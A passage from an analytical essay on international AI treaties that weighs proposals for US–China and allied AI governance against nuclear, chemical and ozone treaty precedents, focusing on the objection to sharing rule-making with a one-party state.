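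A third proposal, in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), combines an inspection agency with a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. The United States, its allies and their companies would build the most powerful models together. Belfield expects the agency to begin without China because of general hostility, Chinese anger at American chip controls and the risk of espionage, none of which is an objection to one-party rule itself.

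But Belfield comes close to the regime objection when comparing projects to build advanced AI. Belfield argues that an allied project would be more legitimate than a company's or a single country's, partly because several democratically accountable governments would run it. Advanced AI may change society so much that it requires democratic consent. This argument is about who should build the technology, and someone could accept it and still want a treaty with China that limits what both sides build.

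Most of the proposals in Hatz's review use nuclear history more loosely, for concepts such as deterrence or for warnings about what failed. Hatz thinks such comparisons can be useful even where the technologies differ greatly, as they do here. AI is software, private companies lead its development, and governments do not agree on how dangerous it is.

### Five features that change the regime objection

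The table compares the older treaties with the draft by Scher and colleagues, which asks the most of its members.

| Feature | Older treaties | Draft on superintelligence | Regime objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over others | Mostly mutual restraint, though some ozone votes bind all members | A standing council of two governments | Stronger |
| Subject of the rules | Weapons and chemicals | Chips and training, but also publishing and teaching | Stronger |
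| Who must stop doing something | Governments, and companies in the case of ozone | Mostly companies and researchers | Could go either way |
| How others can check | Ranges from air samples to nothing | Good for large data centres, poor for research | Unchanged, but easier or harder to tell from distrust |
| Elected legislatures | Usually approved the text | Would have no vote on later amendments | Stronger |

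The council is the biggest departure from the arms treaties. Its first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues compare it to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members. Training between the two thresholds would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Soviet inspectors in Utah could check what left the missile factory but could not stop its work, whereas under this draft a Chinese official could stop a project at an American university, and an American could do the same in Beijing.

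As a last resort, members could also seize chips or bomb data centres, including in countries that had never joined. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. This goes well beyond a truce between enemies, so an American who thought the Chinese Communist Party had no right to make rules for anyone would have much more to object to than Senator Helms did. Brazilians would also have a stronger power objection, because they would have no veto.

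Scher and colleagues consider whether their plan would encourage authoritarianism, since governments might misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They answer that safeguards could reduce this danger, and that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That is a serious reason to want a treaty, but it doesn't explain why China's government should hold one of the two vetoes.

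The regime objection is stronger for the draft's limits on research, because a government that jails people for what they publish would help decide what scientists elsewhere may publish. The older treaties avoided this problem. Under the draft, members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work on more capable AI or more efficient chips, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues want a narrow ban that leaves medical research and other specific uses free. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent, but Congress wrote that law without Soviet involvement. The Act makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. Courts have never settled whether this fits the First Amendment, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine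 that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb.

The draft also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. These protections would help most in a closed society, where an insider may be the only person able to reveal a violation, but a promise not to punish that person is also hardest to believe there.

Rules for private companies could weaken the regime objection, because a legislature usually has to pass a law to enforce them. Congress did this in 1998 for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol. An American company would then be obeying an American statute, which voters could press Congress to repeal. But people would notice limits on AI more than they noticed limits on missiles, because many of them use AI every day. They might resent learning that Beijing had a say in what AI they could have.

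Inspectors could probably find the largest data centres easily. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 advanced chips would also be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect great difficulty below 100. Detection would get harder over time, because better methods have each year cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's level. A few people with ordinary computers might develop new methods. Large data centres are therefore hard to hide, as missiles are, but research could be concealed like the work in the hidden laboratories that undermined the biological convention.

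Scher and colleagues also assumed in 2025 that inspectors could mostly ignore what finished models were doing, since those models could not yet do much to advance AI research. That assumption is already out of date, because AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies.

If inspection worked well, critics of China's part in joint AI rules could no longer rely on the risk of cheating. Those who still objected would be objecting to the regime itself, so inspection would show how many people held that objection, though it would not answer it.

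A vote in an elected legislature gives citizens of a democracy a reason to regard a rule as their own, whoever else helped write it. The draft weakens that reason by letting the two-member council amend the treaty for every country after it takes effect. Brazil's Congress might approve the treaty, and Brazil could then be bound by changes that only Washington and Beijing had agreed to. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, and an AI treaty could copy that rule for everything except urgent technical changes.

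### Would modest exchanges be better than a treaty?

A much smaller arrangement would avoid most of these problems. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that American and Chinese experts meet regularly to share ways of testing models and reducing risks. They suggest starting with the use of AI for cyberattacks and for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and with AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The governments would not trade policy concessions, and the talks would exclude chip controls. They argue that the two governments trust each other too little for anything like arms control, and that demands for concessions would turn a technical discussion into a political one.

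The regime objection barely applies to briefings, because a briefing doesn't make rules. An American official can learn from a Chinese engineer's test results without accepting that Beijing has the right to govern anyone.

Such exchanges carry some risk, because safety research can also make AI more capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of training models on human feedback, which makes them both safer and more useful (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). They judge that rivals may be able to cooperate more safely on methods for verifying agreements and on shared protocols. American and Soviet scientists worked together on verification in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped their governments agree on how to check limits on nuclear tests.

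The main objection to MacCarthy and Schonander's view is that sharing information may not restrain anyone. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information about their laboratories, but the Soviet Union continued its weapons programme for years. MacCarthy and Schonander also report two more ambitious views. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants an agreement that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the two governments could set up a way to manage crises and agree on "red lines", for example over cyberattacks.

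Scher and colleagues add that waiting has a drawback, because chips spread and methods improve while governments build trust. But they also describe a path to their treaty that begins with declarations, shared information and early research on verification. Exchanges would therefore be a sensible first step even for people who want a treaty, as long as someone uses them to work out how inspections would operate, since the two sides could otherwise talk for years without doing so.

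### Should democracies start without China?

Belfield's proposal has a practical advantage over a treaty with China, because the United States and a few friendly governments control most of the supply of advanced chips. They could agree on standards and offer chips to countries that met them. Voters in the countries that wrote the rules could remove their governments, which would answer the regime objection there. Belfield also argues that a clear lead would let the allies spend more time on safety, because they would feel less pressure to race.

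One objection to an American pause is that China would go on developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The allies in Belfield's proposal would avoid this by continuing to build, but Beijing could then see their safety rules as a way to stay ahead.

Hatz finds a warning in the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. One study in the review concludes that Moscow rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Other countries might object to the chip agreement as well, and Belfield concedes that critics could call it unfair in the same way as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

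The ozone treaty suggests how democracies might write AI rules alone at first and still bring China in later. China had little part in the 1987 text and joined only after the other governments had reopened it. China probably wouldn't accept the democracies' AI rules unchanged either. But letting China negotiate changes would make it a co-author, and people who object to writing rules with a one-party state would still object.

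### Two clauses, one treaty

The subject of a rule can matter more than who is in the room. Suppose the United States and China wrote a treaty, open to every country, with these two invented clauses:

- **Accidents:** a government must warn all other members within three days of any AI accident on its territory that could cause serious harm abroad.
- **Political answers:** AI systems open to the public must answer political questions "responsibly", and an American–Chinese committee decides what that means.

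The accident clause has a good precedent. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government did not announce it for two days, until after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Five months later, the Soviet Union and the United States signed a convention requiring governments to report nuclear accidents that might affect other countries. Hatz also describes research on accident reporting in nuclear power and aviation, including advice that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report.

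The political clause has no such precedent among the treaties in this history. The two governments would read its harmless-sounding wording very differently. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", while the First Amendment would prevent the American government from imposing anything similar.

| Objection | Accidents | Political answers |
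|---|---|---|
| Regime | Weak: a warning governs nobody | Strong: a government that bans opposition would help supervise political discussion abroad |
| Recognition | Someone would have to pass on warnings from Taiwan | The committee would have to decide whether an AI system may call Taiwan a country |
| Power | Weak if every member gets the warnings, strong if two governments keep them | Strong: two governments would decide for users everywhere |
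| Trust | Strong: a government or company could hide an accident | Weaker: anyone can ask a chatbot a question and read the answer |
| Terms | People could argue over what counts as serious and how fast to report it | Many people would reject the clause whoever wrote it |

The trust row shows that a rule can be easy to check without being a good rule. The political clause would be easier to enforce than the accident clause, since researchers could ask thousands of systems the same questions. A company might keep an accident secret, and the closed-society argument gives other governments good reason to worry particularly about accidents in China. Inspections and whistleblower protection would help uncover accidents, as would instruments abroad if the damage crossed a border.

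Buchanan and Keohane's criteria separate the clauses more sharply. Democracies could go on consenting to the accident clause without giving up anything important. It would violate nobody's basic rights, and it would give each country warnings it could not produce alone. Its integrity would depend on whether governments actually reported accidents, which outsiders could judge if governments published the reports. The clause could meet the criteria even though an unelected government helped write it.

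The political clause would probably fail almost every test. American courts would not let the government enforce it, so at least one democracy's consent would mean little. If the committee treated criticism of a government as irresponsible, the clause would violate freedom of expression. Countries don't need a common rule here, because each can decide how to regulate chatbots at home. The clause could also damage the public debate through which outsiders are supposed to judge an institution.

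Buchanan and Keohane could reject the political clause on these grounds without mentioning that China is a one-party state. To see whether authorship matters separately, suppose the clause required only that AI systems answer accurately and describe the main opposing views. Most people might accept that text, but the committee would still have to decide which views counted as "main", and one of its two members would answer to a government that imprisons people for trying to organise an opposition party.

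Many Americans would also object to a Canadian on the committee, because they would want no foreign government involved. But the Canadian would answer to voters who can hear opposing views and change their government. The objection to China's regime would remain even if the Chinese member always voted fairly. People decide who may govern them partly through political argument. The Chinese government would help supervise that argument abroad while refusing to let its own citizens use it to remove their leaders.
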